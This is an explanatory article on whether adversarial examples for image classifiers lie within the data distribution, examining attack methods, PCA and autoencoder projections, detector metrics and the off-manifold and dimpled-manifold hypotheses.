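# Can adversarial examples hide in the data distribution? What PCA, autoencoders and two-dimensional plots reveal

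## What would it mean for an adversarial example to be in-distribution?

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model misjudges it, while its true label stays the same. Most research concerns image classifiers, programs that name what is in a picture. In the usual illustration, repeated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network labels a photograph "panda" but mislabels a near-copy that looks the same to people. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network they studied, they found an adversarial example close to each image they tried.

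If adversarial images differ statistically from ordinary ones, a filter could catch them before the classifier acts on them, and a person might even see the difference in a plot. The opposing view is that adversarial examples are "in-distribution". That phrase can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Classifiers, perturbations and attacks

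To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The handwritten digits of MNIST, also widely used in this literature, are grey images of 28 × 28 pixels and so have 784 dimensions. A classifier $C$ assigns a label to every such point. In a neural network, the input passes through a series of layers, each of which turns the previous vector into a new one. The vector at an inner layer is the input's hidden representation. The last layer produces one score per label, called a logit, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

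Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call an input natural if it arose benignly, like the images in ordinary training and test sets. An attacker takes a natural input $x$ that the network $C$ classifies correctly and adds a perturbation $\delta$, so that $x' = x + \delta$ stays close to $x$ but $C(x') \neq C(x)$. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance.

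Two common measures of closeness are the L2 and L∞ norms. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 3/255 gives an L∞ norm of about 0.012 but an L2 norm of about 0.65, because the small changes add up over 3,072 coordinates. Changing only one value by 0.65 gives the same L2 norm but an L∞ norm 55 times larger, and the change shows up as a conspicuous dot.

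The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and the network still classified 51% correctly. Perturbations roughly a sixteenth as large, designed to fool the same network, reduced its accuracy to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why direction matters so much. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with $n$, even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise is not aligned with the weights, so its contributions mostly cancel.

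To find a damaging direction in a real network, attackers use the loss $J(x, y)$, a number that is large when the network gives little probability to the true label $y$. Its gradient with respect to the image records how the loss responds to each pixel value. The main attacks put this to work in different ways:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, tries to raise the loss as far as possible in a single step under an L∞ limit: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$.
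- The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced, pursues the same goal in many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result so that no value strays more than $\epsilon$ from the original.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalises this: step uphill on the loss, then move back to the nearest point in the allowed set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from many random starting points around each image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses.
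- The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that works. Its L2 version minimises $\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x')$, where $\ell$ falls as the logit of the target label overtakes its rivals and the constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

FGSM, BIM and PGD therefore tend to change an image by as much as a fixed limit allows, whereas Carlini–Wagner, on its usual setting, stops soon after the label flips. Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, attacked 9,276 CIFAR-10 images that their network classified correctly. With an L∞ limit of 3/255, FGSM cut accuracy to 17.2% and BIM cut it to 0.5%. Carlini–Wagner cut it to zero, but with changes so small that rounding the pixels to the usual 256 levels essentially undid the attack.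 There is no reason to expect images from such different procedures to share the same statistical signature.

### Four claims behind one phrase

Someone who calls an adversarial example in-distribution may mean any of the following.

1. The image looks unchanged to a person.
2. The image has high probability under the distribution that natural images come from.
3. The image lies on the data manifold, the low-dimensional surface near which natural data are assumed to lie.
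4. The image's point falls inside the cloud of natural points in some projection, such as a two-dimensional plot.

Whether an image looks unchanged depends on human perception, which researchers mostly approximate with a norm. Mądry and colleagues use a small L∞ distance from the original image as a stand-in for perceptual similarity, but add that the field needs more comprehensive notions. The approximation works well for small changes. Kurakin and colleagues limited most of their experiments to changes of at most 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because people perceive such changes as slight noise if they perceive them at all. At 128, FGSM produced images that people could not recognise. Between those sizes, an image can look altered but still be recognisable.

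Any exact image has a probability of practically zero because pixel values form a nearly continuous space, so people use probability density instead, the probability per unit of volume around a point. In many dimensions, samples can almost never fall in the region where the density is highest. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, yet samples never resemble it. Each of the $d$ pixel values varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the deviations add up, so nearly every sample lies in a thin shell about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. For an image the size of CIFAR-10's, that distance is about 55 standard deviations, and the density there is lower than at the centre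 by a factor of about $e^{1536}$. The shell still holds almost all the probability because it has so much more volume.

The typical set is the region where samples actually fall. Formally, it contains the points whose $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average over the distribution. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that a test image at the exact centre of the distribution could therefore reasonably count as an outlier, even though its density is higher than that of nearly every real sample.

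Trained models show the same oddity. Nalisnick and colleagues discuss Glow, a generative model that learns a density from images. When trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of things like frogs, ships and trucks, Glow gives higher density to photographs of house numbers than to its own training data, yet it never generates house numbers. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this with the rule of thumb that probability is density times volume. Simple images, like those of house numbers, occupy a thinner region than complex ones, with less volume, so a model can give them very high density and still almost no probability.

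Their account relies on the manifold idea, which they illustrate with data that lie on a circle drawn in a plane. The plane has two dimensions, but a point confined to the circle can move only along it, so the data have an intrinsic dimension of one. Natural images supposedly behave the same way in thousands of dimensions. Lighting, pose and shape can vary, but most arbitrary combinations of pixel values look like static. Nobody has an equation for the manifold of real photographs. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point out that different lenses corrupt images in different ways and that compression leaves artefacts, so it is very hard to decide whether a slightly noisy photograph has left the manifold or just came from another camera. They therefore used artificial drawings whose generating process they controlled. There is separate empirical evidence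 on whether attacks leave the manifold.

The claim that an example falls inside the cloud in a projection is by far the easiest of these to check, but it implies none of the others. If we project the circle onto a horizontal line by discarding each point's height, the data fill an interval. The centre of the circle lands in the middle of that interval, surrounded by natural points, even though it is a full radius from the circle and has zero probability under the data distribution. The projection also doesn't guarantee that an image looks right. A two-dimensional plot of CIFAR-10 images keeps only two of 3,072 directions, so heavy static built from the other 3,070 would ruin a photograph for a human viewer without moving its dot.

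Learned features behave the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. In the network's feature space, the dogs overlapped heavily with the cats, because training had rewarded features that distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks, but not features that distinguish cats from dogs. The dogs therefore lay inside the cloud of training points, even though they clearly did not come from the training distribution.

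### Why one image is hard to call out of distribution

It is just as hard to judge whether a single image is "out of distribution". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) formally defines the problem using two distributions, $P$ and $Q$. The network's training data came from $P$, a test image comes from either $P$ or $Q$, and the task is to say which. "In" and "out" therefore describe where the image came from. If $P$ and $Q$ overlap, the same grid of pixels could have come from either, and inspecting it cannot show which.

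One could try to define the ordinary region directly, as a set that contains 95% of the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that infinitely many sets qualify. For the standard bell curve, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 contains 95% of the probability, but so does everything below 1.645, and so does the whole line minus a sliver around zero. Choosing the set where density is highest removes the ambiguity only until someone stores the data differently. Density rises where a re-encoding squeezes points together and falls where it spreads them apart:

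$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

Here $f$ is any smooth, reversible re-encoding. It preserves all the information in an image but can reverse which of two images has the higher density. Under fairly weak conditions, we can even choose $f$ so that every point has the same density, in which case density can't identify any outliers. We can still compare densities within a fixed representation, such as raw pixels, but Le Lan and Dinh demand that people state the assumptions behind that choice.

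A training set also has gaps. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, counts the samples and meanings that the training set implies as in-distribution, and notes that a collection of cats and dogs may lack whole breeds. A photograph of a missing breed still shows a dog, but it falls in one of these gaps.

The problem is easier with many images at once. Nalisnick and colleagues' test checks whether the average log-density of a batch matches what the model would produce. A year later, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* concluded that nobody had yet made the typical-set idea work for single images from general distributions. Kindermans and Staats similarly write that the term out-of-distribution "applies poorly to individual images", and ask about the manifold instead.

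The question is well-posed for adversarial examples if it compares two distributions. Let $P$ be the distribution of natural images, and let $Q$ be the distribution of images that a particular attack, at a fixed strength, produces from them. We can then ask how well a given measurement distinguishes samples of $Q$ from samples of $P$. The answer applies only to that attack at that strength, because changing either one changes $Q$.

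### PCA and autoencoders

Many of the measurements that researchers have tried begin by compressing the image. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest method. It looks for the directions along which a set of data varies most, and Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, sets out the mechanics. For $N$ images $y_1, \dots, y_N$:

1. Centre the data: compute the average image $\bar{y}$ and subtract it from each one.
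2. Form the covariance matrix $\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})(y_i - \bar{y})^T$, which records how every pair of pixel values varies together.
3. Find its eigenvectors, the directions $p_j$ for which $\Sigma p_j = \lambda_j p_j$, and sort them by $\lambda_j$. Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the data along $p_j$.
4. Project: keep the first $m$ directions as the columns of a matrix $P_m$ and describe each image by $m$ coordinates, $z = P_m^T(y - \bar{y})$.
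5. Reconstruct: build an approximate copy from those coordinates, $\hat{y} = \bar{y} + P_m z$.

The directions at the top of the list are the leading components, and a PCA plot uses two of them as its axes. The directions at the bottom are the low-variance components. Natural data hardly vary along them, and the plot leaves them out. The reconstruction error is the distance $\|y - \hat{y}\|_2$ between an image and its copy.

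For example, suppose a camera has two pixels that usually brighten and darken together, with covariance matrix $\begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix}$. The leading component is the diagonal direction (1, 1), with variance 9, and the other is (1, −1), with variance 1. Projecting an image at (3, 1), relative to the average, onto the diagonal gives (2, 2). This reconstruction loses the difference between the two pixels, and its error is $\sqrt{2}$.

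Of all linear ways to compress data into $m$ numbers, PCA gives the smallest total squared reconstruction error on the data it was fitted to, so the choice of that data matters. Steinberg and Munro used both a clean-only fit, which learns the projection from natural data and then applies it to the adversarial images, and a joint fit, which learns it from the two together. The adversarial images in a joint fit therefore help determine the axes on which they appear. The popular plotting methods t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep neighbouring points together and need not preserve straight lines, raise further problems.

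An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The first layers, called the encoder, reduce an image of, say, 784 numbers to a short vector of perhaps 16, called the bottleneck. The remaining layers, called the decoder, expand that vector back to full size. Training adjusts all the weights to make the output resemble the original, usually by lowering the squared reconstruction error over many images.

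If every layer is linear and the error is squared, the best possible autoencoder finds the same subspace as PCA, the flat sheet that the leading $m$ components span, but not necessarily the components themselves. Plaut trained a linear autoencoder on MNIST with a bottleneck of 16 numbers, and its weight vectors looked nothing like the principal components even though they spanned nearly the same sheet. An optimal linear autoencoder and PCA therefore produce the same reconstruction of any image, with the same error, but scatter plots of their compressed coordinates may differ because the autoencoder's axes can be skewed and in no particular order.

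With nonlinear layers the sheet can bend, and the network can pick up patterns that PCA cannot. PCA uses only the covariance, which measures only linear relationships between quantities. For example, if one hidden factor $\lambda$ is distributed symmetrically about zero and another is $\lambda^2$ minus its average, the second depends entirely on the first, but their correlation is zero. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) analyses synthetic data with two hidden directions whose strengths are dependent but uncorrelated in this way. PCA and linear autoencoders found only one of the directions. A nonlinear autoencoder with a single hidden unit and a suitable activation function found both, but its reconstruction error on fresh data was higher than the linear autoencoder's. A low reconstruction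 error is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has captured the structure of its data.

### Scoring a detector

A detector of adversarial examples gives each input a suspicion score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Li and colleagues scored the dogs by their distance from the training features and got an AUC of 53.7%.

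The AUC does not depend on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images, of which attackers have altered 100, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 clean images), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right. For half the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. On an even mix of clean and attacked images, which laboratory experiments often use, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) therefore recommends the precision-recall curve when the inputs of interest are rare. The curve plots precision, the fraction of alarms that are right, against recall, another name for the true positive rate.

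All these figures also depend on what the attacker knows. An unaware attacker ignores the detector and tries only to fool the classifier. An adaptive attacker tries to fool both, for instance by adding a term to the attack's objective that penalises suspicious detector scores. Carlini and Wagner distinguish several versions of the adaptive attacker. The strongest has the detector's exact parameters. A weaker one knows only the type of detector and how it was trained, so they train a substitute on similar data, find images that get past it, and hope those images also get past the original.

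## Why can a PCA plot miss a change that fools the classifier?

A two-dimensional PCA plot keeps two numbers per image, whereas the classifier uses every pixel. An attacker can therefore change an image only in directions that the plot leaves out. In a clean-only fit, with the $m$ leading components again as the columns of $P_m$, any perturbation splits into two perpendicular parts:

$$\delta = \underbrace{P_mP_m^T\delta}_{\delta_{\text{in}}} + \underbrace{(I-P_mP_m^T)\,\delta}_{\delta_{\text{out}}}$$

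Here $\delta_{\text{in}}$ is a combination of the plotted components and $\delta_{\text{out}}$ is a combination of all the others. The perturbation moves the image's dot by $P_m^T\delta$, which depends only on $\delta_{\text{in}}$ because $P_m^T\delta_{\text{out}} = 0$.

The classifier's score, defined here as the logit of the true label minus the highest other logit, depends on both parts of the perturbation. If $g$ is the gradient of this score, a small perturbation changes the score by about $g^T\delta_{\text{in}} + g^T\delta_{\text{out}}$. An attacker with an L2 budget of $\epsilon$ who uses only the dropped directions can still change the score by about $\epsilon\|g_{\text{out}}\|_2$, where $g_{\text{out}}$ is the part of the gradient in those directions.

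The dropped part would be harmless if the classifier saw only the PCA coordinates. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) analyses this case. For a linear classifier with weights $a$ on the coordinates $z$, a perturbation changes the score by $a^TP_m^T\delta$, which is zero when $\delta = \delta_{\text{out}}$. An attacker can still change the score through the retained components, and dropping the others lowers accuracy. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024), a network trained on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from their first 16 components classified 43% of test images correctly, compared with 94% with all 3,072. Practical classifiers therefore use far more directions than a plot can show.

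### The scale on CIFAR-10

An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value change by about 3% of its range. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, the L2 norm of the change is at most $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, reached when every value moves by the full amount. If the signs are random, this change spreads evenly over all 3,072 directions on average. Its typical size along any one direction is $1.74/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.031$, so it moves a dot in a two-component plot by about 0.04.

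For comparison, pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, which gives a total variance of roughly $3072 \times 0.25^2 = 192$. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) applied PCA to whole images from a different collection, and the first component, which separated dark pictures from bright ones, held about 24% of the variance. If its share in CIFAR-10 is a quarter, the standard deviation along the first axis is $\sqrt{48}$, or about 7. The random change then moves the dot by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

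Even if the full change of 1.74 lay along the first component, the image's dot would move by only a quarter of a standard deviation. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, an image that started at the centre would still be closer to the centre along that axis than about 80% of natural images.

Prach and Lampert found that the last 1,024 components, by contrast, together hold 0.02% of the variance. By the same estimate, natural images vary along each of these components with a standard deviation of about 0.006, so the random change of 0.031 is about five times the natural spread. Some detectors therefore check these components.

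### A toy example in two versions

A small example shows how a perturbation can fool the classifier without being visible in a PCA plot. In the first version, each input has three coordinates, $u$, $v$ and $w$. The first, $u$, equals the label, which is +1 or −1 equally often. The second, $v$, is noise with a standard deviation of 2. The third, $w$, is zero in all natural data. The classifier outputs the sign of $u + 10w$, so it classifies every natural input correctly.

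PCA ranks $v$ first, with variance 4, then $u$, with variance 1, and drops $w$. For an input with label +1, shifting $w$ by −0.11 lowers the score from 1 to −0.1 and flips the predicted label, but doesn't change the $(u, v)$ plot. Anyone who looked at $w$ would spot the attack at once, because $w$ is zero for every natural input.

The second version replaces $w$ with 100 coordinates, each of which is independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The classifier gives each a weight of 1 and outputs the sign of $u + \sum_i w_i$. In natural data the sum has a standard deviation of $0.03\sqrt{100} = 0.3$, so it almost never outweighs $u$. The attacker shifts every $w_i$ by −0.011. This perturbation has the same length as before, 0.11, and it again lowers the score by 1.1, enough to flip a typical +1 input. This time the attack is not obvious in the dropped coordinates, and how well it shows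 depends on how we look at them:

| What we inspect | Shift, in natural standard deviations | AUC, attacked against clean +1 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The $(u, v)$ plot | 0 | 50% |
| One dropped coordinate | 0.37 | 60% |
| Length of the dropped part | about 0.9 | about 74% |
| Sum of the dropped coordinates | 3.7 | over 99% |

The length of the dropped part does poorly because the noise already makes it about 0.3, and a perpendicular addition of 0.11 raises it only to about 0.32. Length is also a poor guide to how a perturbation affects the classifier, since a random perturbation of length 0.11 in the same coordinates would lengthen the dropped part just as much but would typically change the score by 0.11 instead of 1.1.

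The sum works only because it follows the classifier's weights. PCA could not have found it from natural data, because the 100 coordinates all have the same variance, so every direction among them ranks equally. PCA ranks directions by variance, not by their effect on the classifier, so it can miss the direction in which an attack is visible.

### Why classifiers use directions with little variance

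A classifier can rely on directions in which images hardly differ, because a feature's variance doesn't determine how useful it is for classification. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), a thesis, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which one feature is +1 or −1 according to the class and all the other features are noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first principal component picks out the class. When the standard deviation is 10, the first component is noise and the class feature has the least variance of all. A classifier that uses only the class feature is perfect in both cases.

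The thesis argues that natural images do not typically resemble the second case, because the distance to the decision boundary along the leading components helps to predict how well a network will do on new images. Prach and Lampert's experiments give more mixed evidence. The first 16 components hold 72% of the variance but gave a test accuracy of only 43%. Components 513 to 3,072 hold about 2% of the variance and gave 85%. The last 1,024 components hold just 0.02% and still gave 39%, compared with 10% for guessing.

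Signals this small are easy to overwrite. By the variance estimate above, a typical image's component in the last 1,024 directions has a length of only about 0.2, and two typical images are about 0.28 apart in those directions. Prach and Lampert asked for robustness against L2 perturbations of 36/255, or 0.14, so perturbing each image by the permitted amount can move both to the midpoint between them. Unsurprisingly, Prach and Lampert's robust network failed in these directions even on its training data.

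They also proved that a learner may be unable to learn a robust alternative to such signals. Their construction gives each input several large coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and one tiny coordinate, which PCA would rank last. The label is an arbitrary function of the large coordinates, and the tiny coordinate has the same sign as the label. A classifier that uses the tiny coordinate is 100% accurate, but a tiny perturbation defeats it. A robust classifier also exists, since the large coordinates determine the label, but learning it requires training examples of nearly every combination of them. With $n$ training examples and $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 6$ large coordinates, there are at least 64 times as many combinations as examples, and the robust accuracy of any learning algorithm averages below 51%.

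The thesis measured real attacks on 12 networks trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers and a larger collection called CINIC-10. For each network, it took 10,000 training images, found a nearby point on the decision boundary for each image, and expressed the perturbation in terms of the principal components. The leading components that hold 70% of the variance accounted for less than about 1% of the total perturbation, while those that hold the last 1% of the variance accounted for 40% to 80%.

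A random perturbation would produce similar figures. On CIFAR-10, about 16 of the 3,072 components hold 70% of the variance, and a random perturbation would have about 0.5% of its total there because those components make up about 0.5% of the list. It would also put most of its total into the last group, which contains most of the components. The more informative result is that individual components in the middle of the list received the largest shares. An attack does not need to avoid the two plotted axes deliberately, because they are such a small fraction of the available directions that an attack that ignores them will barely move the image along them.

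*Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) applied PCA to the first-layer activations of a CIFAR-10 network. In its plots, clean and adversarial images looked alike along the first ten components but differed along components with little variance.

### Weights that training leaves at random

Useful signals are one reason for a network to be sensitive in dropped directions. Another applies even where the data do not vary at all. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied the network

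$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \max(0,\, w_i^Tx),$$

whose sign gives the predicted label. ReLU is the name of the function $\max(0, \cdot)$. Their results rest on these assumptions:

- The data have $d$ coordinates but lie exactly in a flat subspace $P$ with $d-\ell$ dimensions, which leaves $\ell$ directions unused.
- The entries of each $w_i$ start as Gaussian noise with variance $1/d$.
- Gradient descent, ordinary or stochastic, trains the $w_i$ on a standard loss with no penalty on large weights. The output weights $a_i = \pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ stay fixed.

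Each training example $x$ changes $w_i$ by a multiple of $x$. Since $x$ has no component outside $P$, the change has none either, and the part of $w_i$ outside $P$ keeps its random starting value throughout training. This part has no effect on natural data, where it only multiplies zeros, but it does have an effect when a perturbation moves the input outside $P$.

Melamed and colleagues first proved that the gradient is large in the unused directions. For an input $x_0$ in $P$ that activates $k$ of the $m$ hidden units, the part of the gradient outside $P$ has a length of at least

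$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$. If half the units are active and 90% of the directions are unused, this comes to about 0.47. A large gradient does not guarantee that a small perturbation will flip the label, since the network's response could level off, so they proved a second theorem. If $\ell \geq 32(m-1)\ln(m^2d)$, then with high probability a perturbation $\delta$ entirely outside $P$ flips the label, and

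$$\|\delta\|_2 \leq 8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}.$$

Here $k'$ counts the active units that push towards the other label. The direction of $\delta$ is the same for every input, apart from its sign. If $k'/m$ and $\ell/d$ stay constant as $d$ grows, the bound depends only on the network's output. The length of an input with coordinates of ordinary size grows like $\sqrt{d}$, so in high dimensions the perturbation is small relative to the input.

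The condition on $\ell$ is so strict that, for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, it allows at most eight hidden units even if almost every direction is unused. Melamed and colleagues attribute the condition to their method of proof, and the gradient theorem does not need it. They saw the same pattern in small experiments where they trained every layer of a five-layer network.

If this explanation is right, shrinking the leftover weights should make the network harder to fool. Two ways to do this are to start training from smaller weights or to add an L2 penalty, which reduces the leftovers by a constant factor at every step. Melamed and colleagues tested the first option by training a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components, then attacking 200 points with PGD. Smaller starting weights made the network harder to fool with unrestricted perturbations and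 with perturbations outside the 32-dimensional subspace, but made almost no difference for perturbations inside it. This is good evidence that leftover weights cause the weakness in that setting.

Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, 98 components hold 90% of the variance and 216 hold 95%, but the other components still hold some, so training adjusts the weights along them and the theorem no longer applies directly. Melamed and colleagues pose curved manifolds as an open problem at the end of their paper. PCA is also less reliable when the manifold is curved. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023), which builds on the theorem, warns that PCA can then count off-manifold directions as on-manifold ones.

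### How far gradients align with the PCA subspace

The theorem predicts that ordinary networks have gradients with a large part outside the subspace of the data. Geyer, Bell and colleagues (2023) measured that part in *On The Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*. They projected MNIST onto 28 principal components, so they knew the subspace exactly, and trained small networks on the result. At each image they divided the length of the full gradient by the length of its projection onto the subspace. A ratio of 1 means the gradient lies entirely inside the subspace. A random direction in MNIST's 784 dimensions would give about $\sqrt{784/28} \approx 5.3$.

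Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images with their correct labels. It brought the network's gradients closer to the subspace than ordinary training did, although its objective doesn't involve PCA. This fits the theorem, because attacks outside the subspace allow training to change the leftover weights.

Geyer and colleagues then trained a network without any attacked images, adding the ratio to the loss to force the gradients towards the subspace. This network was slightly more aligned than the adversarially trained one but much less robust. It resisted FGSM somewhat better than the ordinary network, but its gain against PGD was too small for them to call it robust. Alignment alone was therefore not enough to make a network robust, at least in this small preliminary study.

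*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proves that alignment of the gradient with the data manifold is equivalent to relative robustness against random off-manifold noise, in the limit where the noise shrinks to zero. This result doesn't cover PGD, which takes many deliberate steps of finite size, because the gradient can change direction between steps. An attacker can also stay inside the subspace, where aligned gradients offer no protection.

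### Low-rank perturbations

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that adversarial perturbations occupy few dimensions. If so, a low-dimensional plot might capture them.

Their derivation treats the network as linear near an image $x$. Let $h$ be the gradient of the closest rival's logit minus the gradient of the true label's logit, and let $s$ be the gap between the two logits. The smallest L2 perturbation that closes the gap is

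$$\delta^* = \frac{s}{\|h\|_2^2}\,h.$$

A direction that combines two logit gradients lies in the space spanned by the gradients of all the logits. That space has at most one dimension per label, so at most ten for CIFAR-10. Each gradient step of an iterative attack also lies in such a space, though the space can change as the attack alters the image. Attacks such as FGSM keep only the sign of each gradient entry, so their steps generally fall outside the space.

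These few dimensions come from the classifier, not from the variance of the data. In the first version of the toy example, the smallest perturbation that brings a +1 input to the boundary is $-(1, 0, 10)/101$. It spans a single dimension, the lowest possible rank, but it hardly shows in a PCA plot because 99% of its squared length lies in the dropped coordinate and it moves $u$ by only 0.01.

Liu and colleagues use "low-rank" in yet another sense, to describe the spatial pattern within one image. They treat each colour channel as a table of numbers and examine its singular values, which measure how much of the table a few simple row-and-column patterns can reproduce. When they rebuilt Carlini–Wagner perturbations for 1,000 images from the top 20% of singular values, the median L2 norm rose only from 2.27 to 2.44. This result does not show that perturbations of different images share a subspace.

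There is separate evidence for shared directions. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes a method for finding them, which computes the classifier's gradient at many images, scales each gradient to length 1, and takes the top eigenvectors of the matrix $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_ig_i^T$. This is nearly PCA on gradients instead of images. Earlier experiments found that the subspace spanned by these eigenvectors contains perturbations that fool the classifier, and that the first eigenvector alone works well on a variety of models.

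Such directions would make better axes for displaying an attack's effect, but they can hide an attack in a different way. In the second version of the toy example, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the first axis would show the classifier's score, with natural inputs in two clusters around +1 and −1. A shift of −0.011 per coordinate moves a typical +1 input between the clusters, while a shift of −0.02 moves it to the middle of the −1 cluster, where it looks ordinary. To detect the attack, we would have to plot $u$ and the sum of the small coordinates on separate axes, because practically no natural input combines a $u$ of +1 with a sum of −2.

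## Do adversarial examples lie off the data manifold?

In the first version of the toy example, the attack moved the point off the data manifold, and checking one coordinate was enough to detect it. According to the off-manifold hypothesis, attacks on real networks also move inputs off the manifold, where the network's output is more or less arbitrary because it was trained to label points on the manifold. If so, measuring an image's distance from the manifold should expose adversarial images, but it would not detect any that lie on the manifold.

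### From pockets to dimples

Szegedy and colleagues originally thought adversarial examples were extremely rare errors. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, call this the idea of "rare pockets" in the classification surface. A random test image almost never falls into a pocket, so the network scores well, but a deliberate search finds one close to almost any image. Under this account, the pockets could lie on or off the manifold.

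PixelDefend is a defence from 2017 whose designers used a generative model to show that adversarial images lie where the data distribution has low probability, according to *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022). A classifier sees few training images from such regions, so training has little chance to correct its mistakes there. However, a generative model's density is an imperfect guide to the data distribution, as Glow's high density for house numbers shows. Kindermans and Staats note that attackers later defeated defences of this kind, but they attribute this to the difficulty of learning the manifold rather than to a flaw in the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off it.

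Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training itself creates the weakness. Natural images can be pictured as a horizontal sheet in the middle of a cube, with cats and bowls of guacamole scattered across it. Shamir and colleagues argue that the network's decision boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, passing just below each cat and just above each bowl of guacamole, rather than forming a vertical wall that winds between them, as one might expect.

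Training produces this shape in two phases. The boundary starts in a random position, well above the sheet in some places and well below it in others. Each misclassified training image moves the boundary closer to that image, until the boundary lies close to the sheet everywhere. Training then makes shallow dimples in the boundary, down under the cats and up over the guacamole. Dimples are easier to make than a winding wall, and they can stay shallow if the network's output changes steeply in the vertical direction. To support this account, Shamir and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into two classes and tracked the average distance from 100 images to the boundary during training. It shrank in the early passes through the data and then stayed about the same.

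In this model, an attack moves a cat image a short way down through the boundary. The region below the cat images contains what Shamir and colleagues call pseudo-guacamole, images that the network labels guacamole but that don't look like natural pictures of it. The perturbation looks like static because it is perpendicular to every direction that would make the cat look more like guacamole.

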